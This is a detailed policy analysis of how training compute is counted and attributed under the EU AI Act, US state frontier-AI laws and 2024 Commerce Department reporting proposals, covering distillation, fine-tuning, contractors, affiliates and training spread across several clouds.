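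Evaluations and red-teaming stay out of the total only when they are purely diagnostic. If a developer trains on the answers from a red-teaming exercise, generating those answers resembles generating private synthetic data. The Commission doesn't discuss this case, but its general rule seems to include the compute used to generate them.

Excluding repeated calculations affects the two estimation methods differently. During training, a computer normally stores the intermediate results of the forward pass because it needs them again for the backward pass. To save memory, a developer can discard them and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so the chips do a third more work. The design formula doesn't include this extra work. A developer that starts from chip-hours has to subtract it, unless its utilisation figure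 already leaves it out.

### Seven principles for a broader count

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper on compute accounting, the Forum's brief was the only public set of counting guidelines they knew of, and they noted that it represented industry's interests. They proposed seven principles. The first, much broader than the Forum's approach, is that developers should count all the upstream work that went into a model, including work by others. The next two exempt resources that anyone can get for free and work done only to reduce risk. The other four would allow estimates, require reports that itemise the compute, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update the rules regularly.

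The exemption for free resources differs from the EU rule, which exempts public synthetic data but not public model parameters. Under the EU rule, a company that continues training an open model built with 4 × 10^25 FLOP starts above the threshold. If Casper and colleagues' exemption extends to open models, the same company would start from zero. That would be easier on small companies, but the total would be a poor guide to what the model can do, because the capability gained from the first 4 × 10^25 FLOP remains.

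If developers reported separate figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data instead of a single total, a regulator could recalculate the total if it later changed its mind about what to count. The Commission has not asked for this breakdown in the EU notice. The breakdown would only help with models already above the threshold, since developers do not have to report the rest.

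Separate cost and compute thresholds would cover work that is high in one and low in the other, such as writing training examples by hand, which costs money but takes hardly any compute.

### Whether safety training should count

Casper and colleagues want to exempt risk reduction so that a developer is never penalised for it. Suppose a developer has used 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and is considering another 10^23 FLOP of training to make it refuse dangerous requests. The EU counts this training because it changes the model's parameters. The extra training would take the model over the threshold, which gives the developer a reason to skip it.

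Erben and colleagues advise against any such exemption. It is often hard to tell whether a technique makes a model safer or more capable, and many do both. Training a model to follow instructions carefully, for example, makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want and more useful for almost any task. A developer could label much of its reinforcement learning as safety work, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise.

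Their argument seems stronger for now. The perverse incentive affects only developers within a few per cent of the threshold, and the estimates are too rough to show a difference that small. An exemption would be available to everyone, and could become more valuable to developers as they do more reinforcement learning. The Commission's narrower exclusion of tests that leave the model unchanged is also easier to check.

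### The teacher's compute

The exclusion for distillation could affect the total most, because training a teacher can take far more compute than training its student. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training as methods that regulators often fail to count. These methods mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Of the four methods, the Commission's guidelines now count private synthetic data and reasoning training.

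The exclusion doesn't cover the compute used to run the teacher. If the teacher's answers are private synthetic data, the developer has to count every forward pass that produced them. Some developers instead train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Erben and colleagues would also count the teacher's forward passes here, and the Commission's general rule supports counting them.

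The effect of excluding the teacher's training therefore depends on how much the developer runs the teacher. Suppose the invented company trains its 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and has a 400-billion-parameter teacher process every one of them. The student's training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the teacher's forward passes take 8 × 10^24, for a total of 1.4 × 10^25. The company has to report even without counting the teacher's training. But if the teacher only writes a billion tokens of carefully selected examples, running it takes less than 10^21 FLOP, and the total includes almost nothing of what the student gains from it.

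A company could also train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it in-house and release only a student. It might argue that it didn't have to report the teacher either, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 97 weakens that argument, since it states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could also designate the student as a model with systemic risk if it were capable enough.

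### DeepSeek as a test case

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek as an example of how a narrow count leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model. DeepSeek's own papers support their basic point. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours of training for V3, a general language model, of which only about 5,000 went to the stages after pre-training. Those stages included training on examples from an internal version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, but 5,000 chip-hours could not have covered the training of R1 as well.

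Most of the internal teacher's compute may already be in V3's total, though. DeepSeek built the published R1 from V3's own pre-trained base, and if the internal teacher had the same base, adding all of R1 would count that pre-training twice. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If later stages have the 20 per cent share that Erben and colleagues reported, the missing part is about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding it would bring V3 to about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half the EU threshold.

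The exclusion matters more for the small models that DeepSeek released alongside R1, which it made by fine-tuning other companies' open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning examples generated with R1. The largest started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. If each example was 10,000 tokens long and DeepSeek generated ten for every one it kept, generation and fine-tuning took about 10^22 FLOP, or a thousandth of the EU threshold. Adding this and R1's full 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP to Llama's training compute would give a total of about 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold, although these figures are uncertain by much more than the excess.

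For at least one real model, then, counting the teacher model's compute could decide whether the total crosses the threshold. But it isn't clear that Casper and colleagues' rule would count R1, the teacher in this case, because DeepSeek published its parameters for anyone to use. Their rule would have more effect on a company that uses a closed model as the teacher.

### Why the Commission left teachers out

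Casper and colleagues say that the Commission's draft counted the training of teachers and that the final text dropped it. The AI Office's draft is less clear, and doesn't mention distillation or teachers. It counted the generation of synthetic data and the training of earlier models whose parameters went into the new one. Neither provision clearly covers the teacher's training, because a student learns from its teacher's outputs and doesn't need to take over any parameters. The draft also included any activity "directly feeding into the training", which might cover the teacher's training if read generously. It seems more accurate to say that the final text settled a question the draft had left open. Orrick's comparison does not list distillation among the changes.

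The Commission gives no reason for its decision. The study by Erben and colleagues, who advised the Commission but did not speak for it, offers the closest thing to an explanation. They argue that even with full information about a teacher model, nobody could work out how much its training compute improved the student model.

This is true, but elsewhere regulators count compute without asking whether all of it helped. A developer counts all its pre-training, and the Commission adds the full compute of merged models even though merging brings limited gains. Not knowing the teacher model's compute can't be the whole explanation either, because a company that trained its own teacher has the figure in its records.

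A better argument for the exclusion is that a developer can use one teacher for any number of students. If the full 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of the 400-billion-parameter teacher counted toward every student, even a one-billion-parameter model for a phone would be presumed to have systemic risk. The EU would receive many reports about models that are far from the most advanced. Regulators could avoid this by counting teachers only when the student is above a certain size or cost, and New York's legislature originally chose something similar.

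### The state laws

Under California's SB 53, the 10^26 operations include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models, reward models or failed experiments. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private training text would be above 10^26 by the Commission's method. In California, it could argue that generating text is not training and that its total is only 9 × 10^25.

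Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in 2025, also counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had produced it by distilling another frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gives the definition of distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

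This avoided adding the teacher's compute to the student's. The developer only had to know that the teacher was a frontier model and what the distillation had cost. The $5 million minimum protected small projects, but it would also have exempted the cheapest and most efficient distillation. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. On the assumptions above, generating the data and fine-tuning DeepSeek's largest student would have cost less than $10,000.

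The provision never took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's amendment removed the distillation route along with the cost test. In all three states, a company that distils another developer's frontier model now has to count only the operations used to train its own student model. A company that also trained the teacher is already a frontier developer if training the teacher took more than 10^26 operations, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a student that took fewer.

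## Whose compute is added when contractors, affiliates or other developers take part?

The EU's AI Act makes one party, the provider, responsible for the whole model. The hypothetical company therefore has to add its contractor's 2 × 10^24 FLOP to its own total, and the contractor has nothing to report. The American state laws have no equivalent rule. They apply the compute threshold to the "person" who trained the model and largely leave courts to decide when another company's work counts as that person's own.

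### The EU makes one provider responsible

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. In the European Commission's examples, company A is the provider if it places on the market a model that company B developed for it, or if it uploads its own model to a repository that another company hosts.

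In the Commission's view, a company places a model on the market even if it only uses the model internally, as long as that use is essential to a service the company offers to others or affects people's rights. If a bank commissions a general-purpose model and uses it only to assess loan applications, the bank is probably the provider.

The guidelines also stop a provider from treating one model as several smaller ones. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider or on its behalf belongs to the same model, even after release. If a contractor runs another round of reinforcement learning a year later, the provider adds that compute to the total. An independent company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's compute.

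Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface (an API) without giving them its parameters, which can make it hard to tell who modified the model. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor. That would favour treating the developer as the modifier, although the customer chose the training examples and paid for the work.

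For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it can be the consortium itself. If five organisations each contribute 3 × 10^24 FLOP to one model, the coordinator has to report 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although it supplied only a fifth of the compute. The guidelines don't explain how the coordinator should get the other four figures, or who reports if the members have no coordinator.

A contract can move the reporting duty to another company. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a customer outside the EU, and the customer builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. The developer is normally the provider. But if it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, the customer becomes the provider. If the model is above the threshold, the customer has to report the training compute, even though it took no part in the training.

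### The states add up revenue but not compute

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts affiliates in its $500 million revenue test but doesn't mention them in its compute test. The revenue test applies to a developer "together with its affiliates", meaning anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" it. Under the compute test, a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to pass the 10^26 threshold.

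If a subsidiary with no revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, its parent's revenue can make it a large frontier developer. But if two subsidiaries of the same parent each do 6 × 10^25 operations of training on one model, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the threshold, though neither subsidiary exceeds it alone. California could argue that the parent used the computing power of both, but the definitions contain no explicit rule to that effect.

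Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. Whether an investor is an affiliate depends on control, which SB 53 doesn't define. A technology company with a 20 per cent stake and no say in how a start-up is run would probably not be an affiliate. If the company had a majority of the votes, its revenue would be added to the start-up's, along with the revenue of every other company it controlled.

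A developer that hires a contractor for one stage of training has probably "used" the contractor's computing power, just as it uses a rented cloud. The answer is less clear when the contractor trains the whole model. The client may have "initiated" the training by ordering it, but that word may be meant to cover only developers whose training run has started but not finished.

Suppose the client has $5 billion in revenue and the contractor has $100 million. If only the contractor is a frontier developer, no one has to publish a safety framework. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, warns that revenue thresholds can favour "large buyers who outsource the regulated activity to smaller, exempted parties".

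New York and Illinois go further than California by defining a "person". *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Senate's bill to amend the RAISE Act, counts a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert" as a person. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the final law has the same wording. Two subsidiaries training one model under a common plan would seem to be such a group, so their compute would count together. A data vendor that doesn't know what its text is for probably wouldn't belong to one. Neither bill specifies which member of a group has to file the report.

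| Arrangement | EU | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor does part of the training | The provider adds the contractor's compute | The developer probably adds it, because it "used" the compute | Probably as in California; the two might also be a group "acting in concert" |
| Two subsidiaries each train part of one model | The provider adds work done on its behalf | Affiliates' revenue counts together; the law doesn't expressly add their compute | The subsidiaries can be one "person", with one compute total |
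| A joint venture with its own legal entity trains the model | The venture, if it places the model on the market | The venture; its owners' revenue counts only if they control it or it controls them | As in California |
| Partners train a model without forming a company | Usually the coordinator | Unclear, because SB 53 doesn't define "person" | The partners can be one "person" |

### Does a fine-tuner inherit the original model's compute?

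SB 53 counts the original training run and the developer's later modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but doesn't specify whether that model has to be the developer's own. Suppose a company uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune an open model that another developer trained with 1.5 × 10^26. If the original compute counts toward the company's total, that total is 1.51 × 10^26 and the company may be a frontier developer, although it did less than 1 per cent of the computation. If only the fine-tuning counts, the total is a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold.

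Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the statute seems to include the original model's compute, which he says could produce some odd results. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, although its business has little to do with advancing AI.

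*More on SB 53* takes the opposite view, that a company can avoid the duties by licensing and customising someone else's model. It relies on the requirement that the person itself has used the compute. A commenter objected that the original training run is part of the count, and asked why that wouldn't apply to a fine-tuner.

Curl and the commenter cite the definition of a frontier model, while the post cites the definition of a frontier developer. Both could be right, in which case the fine-tuned model would be a frontier model but the company that fine-tuned it would not be a frontier developer.

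The post's reading seems to me to fit the statute's wording somewhat better. If everyone who trained a frontier model automatically qualified, the requirement about what the person "has used" would add nothing, and courts usually try to avoid making part of a statute redundant. But that requirement also refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original run, so a court could still side with Curl.

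New York's amendment has the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies are not frontier developers under the amendment if they only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them. This should reassure companies that only query a model, but it doesn't clearly cover a company that trains the model further.

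The Illinois text is less favourable to fine-tuners. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", but omits the words about what the person has used. If the final law kept this wording, a fine-tuner with no duties in California could have some in Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law counts the original training run and material modifications to a preceding model, but this does not settle whose compute it was.

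Curl warns that if the original compute is excluded, application companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could fine-tune open models and release products close to the frontier with little oversight. The original developer would still have duties if it had passed 10^26 operations, but its risk assessment might not cover what the fine-tuning changed.

As a compromise, Curl proposes counting the cumulative compute but restricting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He expects California's Department of Technology to make the change, but the department can only recommend it to the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition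 of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power.

California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with this more directly. The blogger thezvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill would have made a fine-tuner responsible for the modified model if it spent $10 million or more on fine-tuning, and the original developer responsible if the fine-tuner spent less. Someone would always have been responsible, but the original developer might have had to answer for changes it knew nothing about.

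SB 53 also leaves some doubt about whether a developer must report on an unrelated company's modification of its model. The duty to publish a transparency report extends to a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. *More on SB 53* proposes a sentence to exclude the original developer in this case, but the enacted section has no such sentence. Still, the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, so an original developer that doesn't release someone else's version shouldn't have to report on it.

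### Splitting a model between companies

If fine-tuners don't inherit the original compute, two companies can produce a frontier model without either becoming a frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and passes it to another, which trains it with 2 × 10^25 more. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the 10^26 threshold, but the first company stopped short of the threshold and the second used only a fifth of that amount.

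Casper and colleagues propose closing this gap by treating several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. Under their definition, if the two companies had agreed to build the model together, their combined total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The definition also covers partners that pass the work along by publishing a half-finished model. Otherwise, the second company could claim the exemption they propose for free, open resources.

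A single company could try the same thing by releasing its own base model openly, then training it further without counting the compute already used. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators keep counting anything the developer itself released shortly before starting the new project, for example within the previous six months. A developer could still wait seven months, but it would then be starting from an older model that its competitors could also use.

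The word "formal" weakens their definition because two companies with a private understanding and no written agreement would remain separate developers. The "acting in concert" wording in New York and Illinois is broader because it doesn't require a formal agreement, but it is harder to apply because a regulator would have to show that the companies were coordinating, not just point to a signed agreement. California could combine the two approaches by adding formal partners' compute automatically and letting the Attorney General prove coordination in other cases.

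None of these remedies would cover companies that are really independent. If a company downloads an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and improves it without contacting the developer, the two are neither partners nor acting in concert. Only a rule that counts the original compute toward the later company's total would cover this case, and it would also cover companies like Airbnb if they fine-tuned a large enough model.

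### Getting the figures from suppliers

Even where the law is clear about which company must add up the compute, that company may not have all the figures. The AI Act gives the AI Office better access to them than it gives other companies. Providers must document the computational resources used for training (Annex XI) and give this information to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The documentation for companies that integrate the model into their own systems (Annex XII) includes the architecture and number of parameters but not the training compute. The EU's code of practice includes a standard form for the documentation.

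The open-source exemption covers both sets of documents unless the model has systemic risk, but to qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture. A company that builds on such a model therefore knows the parameter count, which is one of the two numbers in the design formula, but not necessarily how many tokens the developer used.

That is often enough to rule out the American threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, about 11 times as many as Llama 3.3 was trained on, so the fine-tuner can be fairly confident that the base model is below the threshold without asking the developer. The same model would reach the EU threshold with only about 17 trillion tokens, which is close to Llama 3.3's 15 trillion, so the fine-tuner needs a better estimate. If a company modifying a model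 can neither learn nor estimate the original compute, the European Commission has it use a fixed figure to decide whether it has become a provider.

Doing part of the work does not by itself make a contractor or data vendor a provider, so the duty to keep this documentation doesn't apply to them. The developer has to get the information through its contracts. For a training stage, it needs the chip-hours, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation. For private synthetic data, it needs the size of the model that generated the text and the number of tokens generated, including those the vendor threw away. Asking for this before signing is much easier than asking a year later, when the vendor may have deleted its records.

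A developer has less bargaining power with the seller of a closed model. Suppose the invented company generates its 2.5 trillion tokens by querying such a model instead of hiring the contractor, and its other work comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the closed model uses at least 320 billion parameters for each token, generating the text takes at least 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total reaches the EU threshold. Whether the company has to report therefore depends on the number of parameters used per token, which the seller may treat as a trade secret.

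The company can still make a usable estimate. If it thinks the closed model uses between 50 and 400 billion parameters per token, the compute for the text is between 2.5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Despite this eightfold range, the total varies only from about 8.7 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, or roughly 10 per cent either side of the middle. This is well within the 30 per cent margin that the Commission allows. The guidelines also require the company to document its assumptions and the uncertainty. Missing information about a base model is a bigger problem, since the base can account for almost the whole total.

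The price of the queries gives another check on the estimate. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $2 million buys about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company that paid $2 million for text is unlikely to have received much more compute than that, unless the seller charged less than cost. Casper and colleagues want a separate cost threshold partly because an auditor can check what a developer paid even when the supplier won't disclose its compute. They compare estimating compute with accounting, where companies estimate the fair value of assets that have no exact price, and suggest that regulators publish approved estimation methods and acceptable margins of error.

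The state laws give developers less guidance. SB 53's definitions set no margin of error and don't mention estimates, and its reporting rules don't require suppliers to give developers their figures. The transparency report includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. However, a developer that publishes one to comply with SB 53 is indicating that its model passed 10^26, so if fine-tuners do inherit the original compute, they can tell that they are above the threshold without knowing the exact figure.

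If a regulator suspects companies of splitting the work on a model, the people who did the outsourced part could tell it a lot. California's legislature made that less likely when it removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. The remaining protections cover a frontier developer's employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and those employees may know little about how much compute an outside company used.

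## What happens when training is spread over several cloud providers?

Because each cloud provider sees only its own part of a customer's training, the EU and the three American states place the duty on the developer. Their regulators must therefore rely largely on the developer's own figure. In 2024 the US Commerce Department tried to collect figures from both developers and computing suppliers through two proposals. One required reports from developers and owners of large computing clusters, and the other required them from cloud providers with foreign customers.

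Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, doing half of the work on its own cluster and a quarter on each of two rented clouds. The total is above the American threshold of 10^26, but each cloud provider supplied only 3 × 10^25 operations.

### Executive Order 14110

Both proposals carried out President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect information from anyone who acquired a large computing cluster and from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. For foreign developers, the department had to get the information from American cloud providers.

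The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that also runs export controls, published the proposal for developers and cluster owners in the Federal Register (2024) that September. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies about industries that support national defence. It had already used this power in January 2024, before any permanent rule existed, to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to.

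### The developer's quarterly notice

A company had to notify the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions about the training, the security and ownership of the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. The company had 30 days to answer. After filing a notice, a company with nothing new to report also had to confirm this each quarter, until it had done so seven times in a row. A separate survey, with a lower threshold, would cover models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

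The duty to report applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. An American developer had to report a run wherever the chips were, so it could not have avoided the rule by moving part of the work to a cloud in Norway. But a foreign company renting American chips from abroad did not have to report.

If the developer in the example were American, it would have to report its run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, because this test depends on the size of the run, regardless of who owns the machines. The answer is less clear if the developer trains in stages. The bureau defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including fine-tuning, but gave no rule for adding stages together. A developer that did 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training on one cloud and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning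 on another could argue that these were two runs, each below the threshold. The bureau could reply that both stages trained the same model. The EU avoids this dispute by counting training compute cumulatively.

The bureau estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time, and that complying with the rule would take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, the average would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The bureau expected the number of companies to grow, but it could limit the growth by updating the threshold.

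### The cluster test

The September proposal would also have required a report from anyone who acquired, developed or came into possession of a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained anything on it. The rule covered clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and machines joined by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. Someone who rents chips probably doesn't possess the cluster, so the cloud provider would have reported the cluster and its customer would have reported the training run. The bureau could then have compared the two reports.

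At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of this size takes about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Under the test, the government would therefore have learned where someone could train a model above the reporting threshold in about a month.

The number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so it would take about 101,000 chips at the 16-bit rate or 50,500 at the 8-bit rate. The bureau excluded sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the advertised speed by skipping some multiplications by zero, but it didn't specify the number format. Since developers can do much of their training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for V3, a cautious owner would use the lower chip count.

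| H100 chips counted together | Peak at 16 bits (operations per second) | Peak at 8 bits (operations per second) | Above 10^20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 7.9 × 10^19 | No |
| 60,000 | 5.9 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 | Only at 8 bits |
| 80,000 | 7.9 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^20 | Only at 8 bits |
| 110,000 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^20 | Yes |

An owner with two separate sites of 40,000 chips each would have had no cluster to report at either precision. But if the two sites could work together at 40 per cent utilisation, they would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 37 days, even at the 16-bit rate.

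Whether the sites count as separate depends on the connection between them. The bureau counted machines that are "transitively connected", so if machine A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster. Biden's order had also required the machines to be in a single data centre and set the minimum network speed at 100 Gbit/s. The bureau dropped the first condition and raised the minimum speed to 300 Gbit/s, so a fast enough fibre link could turn the two sites into one cluster of 80,000 chips, which is above the threshold at the 8-bit rate.

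An owner might object that the proposal refers to "data center networking", which could mean only the network inside a building. The proposal is also unclear about whether the 300 Gbit/s applies to each machine's connection or to the whole link between the sites. If two different companies owned the sites, neither would possess the combined cluster, and the developer's notice would be the only report.

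### The proposal for cloud providers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) covered American companies that rent out computing infrastructure on which customers run their own software. A provider had to report a transaction with a foreign customer within 15 days if it "results or could result in" the training of a large model that someone could use for cyberattacks. The report would give the customer's identity, address, means of payment and security practices, along with the training run's estimated number of operations, start and end dates, and type of chip.

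The proposal contained no compute threshold, because the department planned to set the technical conditions later. Until then, a model met the provisional test in Biden's order if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. A model trained at two sites of 40,000 H100s each would not have met that test, however many operations its training took.

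In the simplest of the bureau's four examples, a foreign company signs an agreement with an American cloud provider to train a model that meets the technical conditions. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing service. The American company has to report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model.

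In a third example, an American company agrees to train a model that is too small to count, but changes during training give it reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions. The transaction then becomes reportable, so a provider has to keep checking after it signs the contract. In the remaining example, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines housed in another company's building. The company doing the training has to report, and the owner of the building does not.

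These examples all involve a single supplier that knows, or later learns, what the model will be. Under the bureau's definition, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer if a provider consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids them. A provider whose engineers helped the customer connect its machines to another cloud would struggle to claim that it didn't know about the larger project. But 3 × 10^25 operations takes only about 10,000 H100s running for three months, again at 40 per cent utilisation. A provider that received an order for this amount, and no other information, would have no particular reason to suspect that the model would use four times as much computation.

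A provider that failed to report faced a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the maximum penalty would have been about $42 million. Wilful violations could lead to prison. With penalties this high, a provider unsure whether it had to report would probably have done so.

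### Resellers and subsidiaries

In the January proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated American resellers of cloud capacity as providers, with the same duties. It made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report a covered transaction to the provider, which would have to pass the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller kept failing to comply, the provider would have to suspend supply to that reseller.

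This would have given the cloud provider some information about its resellers' customers, but a reseller only had to report transactions it knew were covered. A customer that rented half its capacity directly from the provider and half through a reseller could still have looked like two medium-sized customers unless someone compared the names.

The bureau also decided not to treat foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers. A customer renting from such a subsidiary could have avoided a report, unless the subsidiary was reselling its parent's capacity and so counted as a foreign reseller.

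### Would one customer's use of two clouds have counted together?

The training-report rules in the January proposal would not have required anyone to add up one customer's training across two clouds. But the rules might sometimes have had a similar effect, because reporting depended on the model that a transaction could help train, with no minimum for the provider's own share of the work. If both providers in the example knew about the whole project, both would probably have had to report it, and the department could have matched the reports by the customer's name. If neither knew, the department would have received no report.

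The proposal's anti-evasion clause applies only to the rules on "special measures", which are restrictions on particular foreign customers or countries. The definition of a "transaction" includes arrangements designed to evade those rules, but the clause doesn't mention the duty to report training.

The bureau also encouraged cloud providers to join a consortium for sharing and analysing data without exposing private information. Membership was voluntary and would have counted in a provider's favour if it asked for an exemption from the identity checks. The consortium was meant to detect malicious activity such as hacking, and the bureau gave it no role in adding up compute. Providers also had to keep their identity records from third parties in most cases, except when sharing security practices and threat information. A customer's chip-hours are not obviously threat information, so providers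 might have hesitated to share them.

Even if the two cloud providers had cooperated fully, they would have found only 6 × 10^25 operations, because the other half of the work ran on the developer's own cluster. An American developer's quarterly notice under the September proposal would have covered that half. A foreign developer with a cluster abroad would not have had to file this notice, yet Commerce had proposed cloud reports for this kind of customer.

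### What became of the two proposals

Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was still a proposal in the copy that the Emerging Technology Observatory collected in November 2024, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The cloud proposal's identity checks for foreign customers came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term. Only the training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers came from Biden's order. Commerce could therefore have continued with the identity checks alone, but it seems not to have issued a final version.

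### Training at several sites

This gap matters more if developers can easily divide the work. Using two clouds one after the other is simple. A 100-billion-parameter model stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 200 gigabytes, which a 10 Gbit/s connection can transfer in less than three minutes. A cluster test based on network speed doesn't detect this sequential use, because the two sites never have to exchange data quickly.

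Training at several sites at once is harder because the chips normally exchange updates at every step, and a slow connection leaves all of them waiting. Researchers have reduced this traffic by letting each site take many steps alone before the sites combine their results. Large companies have also built fast links between their own data centres. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had pre-trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta for joint training.

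Training runs over ordinary internet connections have so far been much smaller. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. By the design formula, this took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because much of the computation goes into generating attempts, which different machines can do independently. The machines send back their attempts and periodically receive new parameters. Prime Intellect used this method for a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute, renting part of a run from a second or third cloud should become more practical.

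The evidence on the largest models is about companies that controlled or closely coordinated their training sites. No developer seems to have disclosed training a frontier model on rival clouds at the same time. But developers can easily use one cloud after another, so lawmakers can't assume that each model has only one cloud provider.

### Know-your-customer schemes

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and several researchers have proposed a similar duty for cloud providers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim propose that providers check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of compute, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) adds roles for cloud companies in securing models, verifying customers' claims about their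 work and enforcing rules.

These checks work best against a customer who hides behind a false name or a shell company. The January proposal required providers to identify anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of a customer or exercised substantial control over it. In the example, both cloud providers may know who their customer is, but they don't know how much computing power it has rented elsewhere.

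Cloud providers could ask customers about their training plans. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to assess whether a customer renting enough compute to train a covered model intended to do so. A rule could go further and require every large customer to state the total compute planned for its model, including work on other machines. Each provider in the example would then know about the full 1.2 × 10^26 operations and would have to report. A customer could understate the total, but it would have to do so in writing to both providers, and investigators could later compare those statements with the customer's bills.

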